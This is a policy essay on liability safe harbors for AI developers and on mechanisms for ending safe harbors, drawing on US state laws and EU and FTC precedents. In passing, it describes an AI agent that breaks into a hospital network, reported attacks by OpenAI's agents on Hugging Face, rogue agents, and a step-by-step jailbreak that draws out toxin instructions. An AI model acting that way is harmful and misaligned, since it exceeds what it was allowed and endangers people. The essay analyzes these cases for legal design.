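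Suppose a furniture retailer loses 50,000 customers' records because it forgot to update an old server. If the customers sue and the retailer cites its written program in its defense, the court must decide whether a program with that gap "reasonably conforms" to the framework. That is very close to asking whether the retailer took reasonable care. The law firm KMK Law noted that the law's flexibility raises extra factual questions, and doubted that the law adds much protection.

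Utah passed a similar defense in 2021 and extended it to claims that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to notify people properly. A company loses the Utah defense if it knew about a threat, did not act within a reasonable time, and the threat then caused the breach. Iowa followed in 2023. Laws in Connecticut (2021) and Texas (2025) protect companies less. They block only punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, so customers can still recover their losses. Texas limits this protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees and sets lighter requirements for the smallest. In 2024 Florida's governor vetoed a broader bill, partly because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

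Most of these laws sensibly deal with outdated frameworks by tying protection to the current version and giving companies time to switch. Ohio and Iowa allow a year, Connecticut allows six months, and Texas allows a year or until the date set in the new standard, whichever is later. When NIST published a major revision of its main framework in February 2024, an Ohio company that relied on it had until February 2025 to conform. But the Ohio legislature still has to amend the law's list of frameworks before a company can rely on an entirely new one.

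No court seems to have decided a prominent data-breach case on the basis of any of these defenses. Many such cases settle, or end early because customers cannot show that the breach hurt them, so courts seldom reach a defense that a company must prove with evidence. That leaves very little evidence on whether the laws made companies more secure.

### The AI proposals and their present status

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products at work. If a doctor relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could sue the doctor but generally not the developer. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documentation, tell professionals about the product's known failures and keep this information up to date. Reckless developers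 would get no protection. The bill assumes that a professional can judge when to trust the tool, so it would not cover a developer whose model helped a terrorist.

California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would set up voluntary review panels to test AI programs. Under the bill's 2025 text, developers whose models passed this review would have had a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, hoped other states would copy the bill, according to press coverage in the California State Senate's *In The News*.

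The Texas and Colorado AI laws include defenses, but only against enforcement of those laws by the state attorney general. The Texas law mainly forbids certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. Colorado's 2024 act covers discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring. Neither defense would stop an injured person from suing a developer for negligence.

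| Measure | What the developer does | Who checks | What the developer is protected from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publishes documentation and known failures | Nobody in advance | Lawsuits over professionals' use of its product | Federal bill; not law |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Obtains voluntary certification | Private panels under state supervision | Lawsuits over injury and property damage | Stalled in 2025; does not appear to have become law |
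| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes a safety protocol and a report, and follows the protocol before release | Nobody | Lawsuits over the largest disasters | Did not pass the state Senate in the 2026 spring session |
| Texas AI law | Finds its own violation through feedback, testing or a qualifying internal review | Attorney general | State enforcement of that law | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado AI act of 2024 | Finds and fixes its own violation and follows a recognized framework | Attorney general | State enforcement of that act | Postponed to June 2026, with further changes planned |
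| FRONTIER Act | Hires a licensed outside assessor | The assessor and the Commerce Department | Nothing | Federal bill introduced in July 2026 |

Only the RISE Act, SB 813 and SB 3444 offer developers protection from claims by people they have injured. Colorado's legislators planned to revise their act before it took effect, so the 2024 text may be out of date.

### What Illinois SB 3444 would have protected

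SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. Under the bill, the harm must occur either because someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

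Oddly, this definition can reduce a developer's liability when its AI does more harm. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital network and shuts down its equipment. If 99 patients die and nobody else is hurt, their families can sue the developer for negligence. If one more patient dies, the bill blocks all 100 claims, provided the developer meets the bill's conditions. At $5 million a claim, the developer's possible liability falls from $495 million to zero. The public most needs developers to prevent the largest disasters, even if, as a supporter might argue, only those disasters threaten a company's survival.

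### A careless developer that qualifies

To qualify, a developer must publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol must cover subjects such as testing, danger thresholds, safeguards and security, but a "high-level summary" of each is enough. At release, the developer must also publish a report that summarizes its test results and what it did about any risks it found.

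Suppose developer A promises to test its models for weapons risks "using internal testers and appropriate methods." Two employees with no training in biology spend an afternoon on requests copied from last year's test. The model refuses them all, and the developer publishes the result and releases the model. A biologist could have found within a day that the model gives dangerous instructions if a user asks for one small step at a time. Six months later, a group uses this method to make a toxin that kills 300 people.

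The victims' families could probably show that A was careless. But recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and A's staff believed the model had passed. The promise in A's protocol was also so vague that A's conduct satisfied it. The bill would therefore protect A from having to compensate the families.

Developer B's protocol promises 80 hours of testing by two virologists, but they finish only 60 before release. If someone misuses B's model in the same way, B may lose its protection because it did not follow its protocol, even though it did far more than A. The bill requires developers to keep their promises until release, not just publish them. But nobody reviews whether the promises are any good, so a developer's lawyers would have reason to make them as vague as Baxter's or American Express's warnings to investors.

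The bill has other gaps:

- The protocol must describe how the developer will watch for harm after release, but the developer only has to follow the protocol before release. It could stop monitoring a month later and keep its protection, unless a court found this reckless.
- A developer can skip the protocol and report for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated. Developers often need to test a model to learn whether it is different.
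- Developers may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from what they publish, without explaining the removal or showing the full text to a regulator.
- The bill does not specify who must prove recklessness. If the families must, they would need the developer's internal records to show what its staff knew. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that proving intent would be very hard where AI is involved (Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

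### Qualifying through the EU or a federal agency

Under the Illinois bill, a developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for liability protection by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The bill doesn't require proof that the developer complied, so a developer that signed the code and then neglected it could still argue that it qualified.

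The other alternative is an agreement with a federal agency that lets the agency test the developer's models and publish information about those already on the market. The developer does not have to pass the tests or act on the results. It certifies to the Illinois attorney general that it has such an agreement. A false certification would violate the bill, but the bill sets no penalty for one. This is a serious omission, because many companies falsely claimed to belong to the US–EU Safe Harbor.

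Another provision treats a developer as complying if it follows a different state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53 would plausibly count, and the leading developers already have to obey it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed testing agreements with a federal institute in 2024 and signed the EU code in 2025. Illinois could therefore have given them immunity for things they had already done or already had to do.

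OpenAI's Chris Lehane had already proposed counting outside commitments in August 2025, when he wrote to California's governor to argue that developers following federal and international frameworks should have a safe harbor from the state's rules. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called this an attempt at regulatory arbitrage, or choosing the most convenient regulator. There is a good argument for sparing developers duplicate paperwork, as SB 53 does for incident reports, but using the same paperwork to cancel victims' claims is much harder to justify.

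SB 3444 would also have stopped applying as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, and it had no clause preserving protection for models already released. A developer that relied on it could have lost its protection because Congress passed a disclosure law with no liability provisions.

### OpenAI's support and withdrawal

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). It said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and said transparency laws should hold companies accountable.

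The bill attracted little outside support. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune that it offered nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll is weak evidence about a better-designed safe harbor, because the group opposed the bill and few people would favor an exemption without hearing what the public gets in return.

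In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability safe harbor. The company said it had backed the bill for contributing to a more coordinated approach to AI safety, and that people had mistaken its silence on liability for an endorsement (Miller, 2026, in *It's just a bill*). This explanation is hard to accept in full, because liability protection was the bill's main provision and the publishing requirements were only conditions for getting it.

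Illinois's SB 3444 went back to the Senate's assignments committee on May 22 without a vote in the full Senate, according to the bill's official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois passed SB 315 instead, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

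Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors to check that they follow it. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators added a clause clarifying that private citizens cannot sue under the law. An injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, so the clause does not give developers immunity.

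### The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors

An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own plan would catch developer B's missing 20 hours but might approve A's afternoon of testing. The FRONTIER Act therefore has two kinds of outside review. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their published framework. The very largest, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body, to judge whether the framework is good enough.

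The organization would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. That judgment is very difficult, but it is the right one to make. An assessor who saw A's test could report that it was inadequate even though A had kept its promise.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the assessor reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any weakness, and the assessor has another seven days to say whether that plan is enough. If new information overturns an earlier approval, the assessor must report this within a week of reaching that conclusion. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

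The department would also have to revoke an assessor's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. This protects against staleness better than Ohio's one-year period, because the department would not have to wait for a standards body to publish a revision. The bill contains no penalty specifically for leaving an ordinary weakness unrepaired, but the department's regulations could add one.

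The immunity for assessors is very generous. Victims of a disaster could sue an assessor only over a death or serious injury that it caused through willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than in most civil cases. An assessor that followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The immunity is probably this broad because few organizations would accept a fee of a few million dollars if one mistake could make them liable for billions. But immunity removes one reason to be careful, and the developer still chooses and hires the assessor, so the assessor's main incentive to be careful would have to be the threat of losing its license.

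TechNet, an industry group, argued that the audits in Illinois's SB 315 would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Both points also apply to the FRONTIER Act, although federal rules would give its assessors more guidance.

The bill would not give developers immunity in return for an assessment. It would preserve state laws that apply to everyone, which should include ordinary negligence law. A good assessment could still help a developer in court, since judges and juries often treat following a recognized standard as evidence of reasonable care. But an assessment that the developer ignored could help victims prove recklessness.

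### Arguments for and against protection

The main argument for a safe harbor is that it makes liability more predictable. Nobody knows exactly what reasonable care means for a frontier model, because courts have decided very few cases. After a disaster, a jury may think the danger was obvious even if experts had missed it. A developer that did everything the experts recommended could still lose billions of dollars, and that fear may delay useful products.

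Protection can also encourage developers to disclose risks and adopt good standards. Both arguments were stronger before California, New York and Illinois began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, because a state does not need to offer immunity for a report it can require. It may still need to offer something to developers that voluntarily go beyond the law, such as by paying for a much tougher assessment.

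Jarrett Catlin of TechNet told Illinois senators that a patchwork of state laws is difficult for smaller companies to follow. His argument supports a single set of safety rules, but does not explain why developers that follow them should get immunity.

The first argument against protection is that it weakens developers' incentive to prevent harm. Suppose better testing would cost a developer $30 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The testing prevents $50 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing. Under negligence law, a developer that skips the testing faces a 1% chance of a $10 billion claim, or $100 million on average. A developer that does the testing owes nothing if courts judge its care correctly. Testing therefore saves the developer money if victims would have more than a 30% chance of proving carelessness. Under SB 3444, testing would save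 nothing in damages, so the developer would do it only if it cared enough about its reputation or the victims.

Another danger is that developers could capture the standards that protect them, because they know the most about their models and have the most reason to influence those standards. They could favor tests that they already pass or that new competitors can't afford. Protecting developers also leaves victims uncompensated unless somebody else pays. The terrorists who used A's model would be liable to the 300 families, but they are unlikely to have $1.5 billion.

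### The federal government's refusal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability exemption for AI labs at a House hearing on September 15, 2026. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated this on CNBC six days later and said OpenAI's management was responsible for an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

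Bessent said AI companies were asking for such an exemption. But the antitrust waiver that Amodei had requested three days before the hearing would not have blocked claims by people injured by AI models. Bessent had more reason to suspect OpenAI, which had backed SB 3444 in the spring, though it had since disowned the bill's safe harbor. Confusing the two kinds of protection could make a modest antitrust safe harbor for safety research as unpopular as immunity for disasters.

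His argument also depends on courts being willing to hold developers liable. In October the White House favored lawsuits over new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubted that existing US law covers AI agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If an agent does something that nobody asked for or expected, the developer may argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If that defense succeeds, denying the developer immunity does not help the victims, because they have no good claim.

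Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, to clarify when AI developers are liable for harm their agents cause. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

### Strict liability as the opposite approach

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model state bill that goes much further. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

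The model bill covers disasters that kill 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, nearly the same scale as SB 3444, but reaches the opposite result. Developers A and B would both be liable for the toxin deaths, however well they had tested. A developer could not argue in its defense that the AI model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Deaths over a year would be counted together, so the bill would cover an AI model that contributed to 100 separate deaths in that time.

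Under strict liability, the families would not need a long argument about what A's testers should have done. They would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths, which may be difficult if the group also used textbooks and other software. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no standard mentions, since they would pay for any disaster they failed to prevent.

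The model bill would make every frontier developer that contributed to the model's dangerous abilities or release liable for the full damages, leaving them to divide the cost among themselves. If a developer published a model's weights and another frontier developer removed the safeguards but had no money to pay damages, victims could collect everything from the original developer. That protects victims, but it could discourage developers from releasing weights even when researchers and small companies would benefit.

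No liability rule works well if the developer cannot pay. In the testing example, a developer that can pay $10 billion in damages has a reason under strict liability to spend $30 million on tests, because they reduce its expected damages by $50 million. If the developer has only $4 billion, the tests save it $20 million, so it doesn't pay for them. Requiring developers to carry insurance would reduce this problem, but the model bill does not do so. Even with insurance, governments would still need to set direct safety rules for disasters larger than any insurer would cover.

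### Conditions for a limited defense

If lawmakers want to reward developers that follow good safety rules, they could copy Connecticut's cybersecurity law and protect those developers only from punitive damages. Suppose a jury awards the 300 families $1.5 billion in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages. A developer that qualified for the protection would avoid the $3 billion but still owe the families $1.5 billion, so it would have a strong reason to qualify and would still have a reason to prevent the disaster.

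To receive this protection, the developer should have to prove that a licensed assessor had found its safety plan adequate within the past six months, and that it had made the repairs the assessor called for. The regulator should assign the assessor so that developers can't choose a lenient one. The developer should also have to follow its plan both before and after release. A developer with a small shortfall, such as B's missing 20 hours, should keep the protection if it told the assessor promptly and the assessor judged that the remaining tests were enough.

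Utah's exclusion for known threats should apply too. If a developer's staff learned that users could get weapons instructions one step at a time, and the developer did nothing for two months, it should lose the protection however good its last assessment was. The exclusion would also stop a developer from relying on an approval after its own tests showed the approval was wrong.

Ohio allows a year to adopt a revised framework, which is too long for AI because a developer may release several models in that time. Ninety days would suit ordinary revisions better. When a revision responds to a newly discovered danger, the regulator should be able to require compliance within days, and immediately for any model not yet released.

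## Ways to end a safe harbor

Ohio's one-year period for adopting a revised security framework updates a safe harbor without ending it. Lawmakers, officials and judges can end or narrow one in at least seven ways, which differ in how much warning users get and whether they stay protected for past conduct.

| Method | Who decides | Notice to users | Past conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sunset | Lawmakers, when they set the date | The whole term, though renewal may stay in doubt until the last day | Usually protected if the law covers acts during the term | The cyber threat sharing law, which lapsed in 2025 |
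| Periodic renewal | An official, after users make their case again | A known date | Usually protected | Copyright exemptions for security research |
| Measured trigger | Often a regulator, once a measurement passes a limit | Short, unless the law adds a transition | Depends on the law | EU rule for contracts covering over half of a market |
| Agency withdrawal | The agency | Often none for guidance | Often at the agency's discretion | The antitrust safety zone in 2023 |
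| Court invalidation | Judges | None beyond the lawsuit itself | Open to challenge | The *Schrems* judgment |
| Tighter conditions | The legislature or agency | Usually a compliance date | Usually protected on the old terms | The 2022 rules on trading plans |
| Removal of one user or certifier | The regulator | Usually a warning and a chance to reply | Usually protected | Aristotle, a certifier of children's websites |

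Periodic renewal requires the people who benefit from a safe harbor to justify keeping it, but this can become a formality. Since 2018, the US Copyright Office has let supporters of an existing exemption request renewal with a short declaration, and it generally recommends renewal if nobody raises a meaningful objection. This saves users from arguing the same case every three years but makes a thorough review less likely.

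### Expiry and withdrawal in EU competition law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions, such as giving consumers a fair share of the benefits. A block exemption is a regulation that treats a category of agreements as meeting these conditions. Unlike the American safety zone, it binds national courts.

Some European Commission exemptions expire on set dates. Under its "evaluate first" principle, the Commission reviews each exemption before that date and then renews it, changes it or lets it lapse (European Commission, 2023). After a broadly positive evaluation, the Commission replaced the exemption for contracts between suppliers and distributors with a revised version when it expired on May 31, 2022.

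The exemption for shipping consortia ended differently. Container lines often share ships on a route while selling the space separately. From 2009 a regulation exempted groups with a combined market share of up to 30%, provided they did not fix prices, and the Commission extended it in 2014 and 2020. In October 2023 it decided against a third extension. The European Commission's *Expiry of Commission Regulation (EC) No 906/2009 of 28 September 2009* (2023) gives these main reasons:

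- Few consortia still qualified in 2020. All of those included one of the five largest carriers, which also belonged to a non-exempt consortium on the same route. The exemption was therefore no longer helping small lines compete with large ones.
- No carrier named the exemption as a factor in its decision to join a consortium.
- Carriers called the terms clear, but even large ones with experienced lawyers misunderstood them, for example in calculating market share.
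- Carriers could not show what prices and service would have been like without consortia, so the evidence of benefits to customers was inconclusive.

The last reason mattered because the exemption was due to expire, so the Commission needed evidence to justify extending it and did not find enough. If the exemption had been permanent, the same inconclusive evidence would have made a weak case for repealing it.

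Carriers had 198 days between the decision and the expiry on April 25, 2024. gCaptain reported that their trade body, the World Shipping Council, predicted "a period of uncertainty." Alexander Whiteman of The Loadstar reported a warning from Simon Heaney of the research firm Drewry that the decision might backfire on the carriers' customers. The law firm Reed Smith thought the reasoning debatable because market conditions had changed little. Britain had kept its own copy of the exemption after leaving the EU, and its competition regulator, the CMA, also let it expire.

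Large carriers kept cooperating after the exemption expired in April 2024. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced the Gemini Cooperation that January, knowing the exemption was ending, and began joint services a year later. Their filing with the US Federal Maritime Commission, which they amended in early 2026, covers ship sharing between the United States, Asia, the Middle East and Europe. But this is weak evidence about the effect of expiry because, according to European Commission answers reprinted by EUbusiness, most consortia already fell outside the exemption and cooperated anyway. There seems to be no published count of smaller consortia before and after the expiry.

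Carriers now assess their own agreements under general competition rules. These include an exemption for joint production, which applies only up to a market share of 20%. A consortium with a 25% share therefore lost its automatic protection, though its agreement may still be legal.

The Commission can also withdraw an exemption from a single agreement before the exemption expires if that agreement has harmful effects (Article 29 of Regulation 1/2003; EU, 2009). A national authority can do the same within its own territory if that territory is a distinct market. The authority has to prove that the agreement restricts competition and that it fails at least one of the four conditions. Withdrawal affects only the future, according to the European Commission's (2022) guidelines.

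The guidelines cite two uses of earlier versions of this power, in 1991 and 1992. In the 1992 case, two German ice cream makers had exclusive contracts with shops, and Mars complained that it could not get its ice cream into those shops. Individual withdrawal suits a problem like this because it leaves harmless contracts elsewhere alone. The heavy burden of proof may help explain why the guidelines cite so few cases.

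If similar restrictions cover more than 50% of a market, the Commission may remove the distribution exemption from all of them through a new regulation. It must give companies at least six months to adapt, and their earlier conduct stays exempt. The Commission doesn't have to act when coverage passes 50%, so the threshold is only a reason to investigate. These powers may change, since the Commission planned to propose revising Regulation 1/2003 in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

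### The removal of Aristotle

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. A website can join a private program that checks its compliance. If the website follows the program's rules, the FTC treats it as complying with the FTC's rules. Millar and Marshall (2021) describe this as an incentive for companies to support self-regulation.

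Aristotle International, a company known mainly for political data, ran one of the seven approved programs from 2012. In early 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members sufficiently. FTC staff considered the company's response inadequate and said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, and on August 4 the FTC announced its removal, the first in the two decades since the rule took effect.

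The websites that had paid Aristotle lost their favorable treatment. They still had to obey the children's privacy rule, and could comply directly or apply to another program. The FTC announced no transition period and did not say how it would treat their earlier conduct. Aristotle's chief executive, John Phillips, said that "two or three small clients" had used the service in recent years, according to MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*. In a statement carried in MLex's *Aristotle International says it respected COPPA privacy rules* (2021), the company gave the number as two and called the withdrawal a business decision. There seems to be no public account of what those clients did next.

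Removing a certifier can punish its customers who did nothing wrong, but leaving their protection in place could shelter websites that nobody checked properly. A better rule would give each customer 60 days to pass another certifier's assessment. The customer would keep its protection in the meantime, except for violations it already knew about.

Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, saw "a clear conflict of interest" in certifiers depending on fees from the companies they oversee. Millar and Marshall, both lawyers, replied that industry funding does not necessarily remove a certifier's independence, and that the programs had been largely successful for more than twenty years. But only one certifier was removed in that time, which could mean either that the certifiers did their job well or that the FTC seldom looked closely.

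In 2025 the FTC tightened the rule, giving companies 365 days from publication to meet most of the new requirements and setting separate dates for some of the certifiers' duties. Certifiers must now publish lists of their members, so the public will be able to see which companies are affected if the FTC removes another certifier.

### Whether sunsets produce real review

Supporters of sunset clauses expect them to make lawmakers examine a law before renewing it, while critics expect lawmakers to renew it without much thought. The shipping exemption gives some support to both views, since the Commission renewed it twice before letting it expire after a critical evaluation.

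*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) examined temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. These rose from 3.49% of all new laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of them expired, contrary to the common belief that temporary laws nearly always become permanent. But the findings also challenged the idea that legislators use temporary laws to learn what works. A law can expire because its purpose has passed or because nobody bothered to renew it, so a high expiry rate is not evidence of careful review.

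Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt studied sunset laws in American states from 1963 to 2022, including laws that end agencies and laws that end regulations. They compared income changes in states that adopted sunsets with those in states that did not. For some states, they also built a "synthetic" comparison from a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. Adoption was associated with a rise of about 27% in economic output per person within ten years, according to the Archbridge Institute, and the gains tapered off after about five years.

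An effect that large is hard to accept, because few state agencies or rules could plausibly hold back a quarter of an economy. It shrank meaningfully when the researchers left out poorly matched states. The study also measured output, not the quality of reviews. Its most useful finding is the timing of the effect, which fits the researchers' explanation that the first reviews remove a backlog of useless agencies, then the surviving agencies learn how to get through a review and the process becomes routine.

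Tennessee has one of the strictest sunset rules, under which new regulations expire within about a year unless the legislature renews them. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports a gain of roughly $3,000 per person there relative to a synthetic comparison state, but its results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive. The institute favors sunsets. Tennessee's legislators commonly renew many regulations in a single bill, so even a strict rule does not guarantee that anyone reads each one.

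Sunsets can also shift power without improving the law. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives a legislature influence over an agency's agenda by making its threat to end the agency credible. Senator Rand Paul had similar leverage over the cyber threat sharing law. An expiry date for a safe harbor is therefore most useful if someone has to publish an evaluation beforehand and an unrelated dispute cannot easily block renewal.

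### Notice, reliance and retroactive change in US law

American law gives people some protection when the government changes its policy, but much of that protection applies only against the government. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) concerned broadcasts from 2002 and 2003 that contained brief swearing or nudity. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided only in 2004 that such brief moments could be indecent. The Supreme Court set aside the FCC's orders because the broadcasters had no fair notice of the stricter policy.

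A company that relied on official guidance may also have a defense to a criminal charge. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted a company for discharging waste into a river. The Army Corps of Engineers had long interpreted the law as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the law covered other waste too, but allowed the company to argue that the Corps's regulations had misled it. Courts are much less willing to excuse a company that relied on informal advice from a single official.

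New statutes and regulations usually apply only to future conduct. Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts presume that a statute does not attach new liability to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) held that an agency cannot issue a retroactive regulation unless Congress has expressly authorized it to. But when the Supreme Court applies its interpretation of federal law to the parties in a civil case, other courts must generally apply it to every case still open, including those about events before the ruling (*Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation*, 1993). A company could therefore lose a defense for past conduct if a court decided that an agency never had the power to create the safe harbor.

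None of these rules reliably stops a private plaintiff whose claim the agency's guidance never blocked. Congress can solve this by writing a defense into the statute for those who relied on the guidance. Under the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, an employer can defend itself against an unpaid-overtime claim by proving that it followed a written Labor Department ruling in good faith. The defense survives even if the department later withdraws the ruling or a court finds it invalid. Such a defense is much stronger protection than an agency's promise and would suit AI developers who share evaluations under official guidance.

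Agencies also have to justify withdrawing a safe harbor. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to end a program that protected some young immigrants from deportation, partly because officials had not considered how people had come to rely on it. But this duty is hard to enforce when the safe harbor is only a statement of the agency's enforcement plans, because courts often decline to review such a withdrawal.

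In a recent case of formal protection, Delta and Aeromexico had antitrust immunity to coordinate their flights between the United States and Mexico. The US Department of Transportation began moving to end it in January 2024, and in 2025 gave the airlines until January 1, 2026, to wind down their joint operations, according to PaxEx.Aero. The department objected mainly to Mexico's treatment of airlines at Mexico City's main airport. PYMNTS reported that the airlines planned to keep selling seats on each other's flights, which did not require immunity.

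An appeals court paused the order in November 2025 and had vacated it by August 2026. DLA Piper (2026) noted that the order, unlike the department's 2016 analysis, had no updated market figures for travel between the two countries and no forecast of competition if the venture continued. An agency that may later want to end a safe harbor should therefore collect evidence from the start on how it is working.

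### An exit for an AI evaluation-sharing safe harbor

Suppose Congress protects AI developers from triple damages when they share safety evaluations through an independent third party. The protection begins on January 1, 2028, and lasts three years. The antitrust agencies can renew it for another three if they publish an evaluation and participants show that sharing has made models safer. Because the agencies decide on renewal, a senator could not hold it up over an unrelated dispute.

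Every March, the third party reports who took part, which tests they used, which applicants it rejected, and how often a warning led another developer to find or fix a fault. Participants might exaggerate the last figure, so the agencies check a sample against the developers' records.

A listed test gets an early review if it shows either of two signs of being obsolete. The first is evidence that a model that passed the test can still give the dangerous help the test was meant to detect. The second is that every new frontier model over six months scores above 95 out of 100, so the test can no longer rank them. Anyone may submit the evidence, because participants could have reasons to keep quiet about a test their models pass. Protection doesn't end automatically when a review starts, because a rival might submit a trivial flaw to break up the exchange.

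Suppose an outside researcher submits such evidence on June 1, 2029. The agencies have 60 days to decide, and on July 31 they give notice that they are removing the test from the list. Protection for sharing its results ends 180 days later, on January 27, 2030. Two developers who share results on January 10 stay protected even if a customer sues in 2032, but they would not be protected if they shared the same results on February 1.

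That is almost eight months after the evidence arrived, and developers may release several models in that time. Two additions would make the delay less dangerous. First, a replacement test should qualify for protection on the day the agencies approve it, rather than in January. Second, from July 31, anyone sharing results from the old test should have to warn that it can miss the danger. Otherwise a developer might receive a reassuring score and skip a better test.

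| Part of the design | Harm it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year term | Protection that continues because nobody reviews it | Less investment in sharing as the end approaches |
| Yearly data | A withdrawal based on guesses, which a court may overturn | Staff time, and a risk of leaking commercial information |
| Early review | Reliance on a test that misses a known danger | Frequent reviews, some of them unnecessary |
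| 180 days' notice | A sudden stop to useful warnings while lawyers rewrite agreements | Harmful sharing may stay protected for six months |
| Grandfathering | Silence from developers who fear later lawsuits | Victims of harmful sharing during the term recover less |

Grandfathering would reassure a cautious company like the one in the earlier reporting example, but without a limit, developers could rush commercially useful information through the exchange in its last weeks. It should cover only exchanges that met all the conditions and took place under a plan the developers filed before the agencies gave notice.

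The right notice period depends on how much harm continues during it. Suppose sharing a kind of score reveals developers' launch plans, which weakens competition and costs customers $100,000 a day. A 180-day notice period would then cost customers $18 million. If six developers would each spend $5 million adjusting to a sudden end but only $1 million with notice, the notice would save them $24 million and be worth giving. If the harm were more than about $133,000 a day, it would exceed that saving.

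The agencies should be able to immediately suspend protection for one developer or one kind of information if they publish a finding that waiting would cause serious harm. The suspension would end after 30 days unless a judge extended it, and information already shared under the safe harbor's conditions would stay protected. This power makes the safe harbor somewhat less dependable, and an official could misuse it against a company that had criticized the government, so a judge should review any suspension quickly.

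Even immediately suspending the safe harbor would not stop an exchange that had become dangerous. If hackers broke into the third party's computers and could read the methods for growing a virus, developers who kept sending such methods would lose their antitrust protection but would not necessarily be breaking any law. The government would need a separate power to order the developers to stop.
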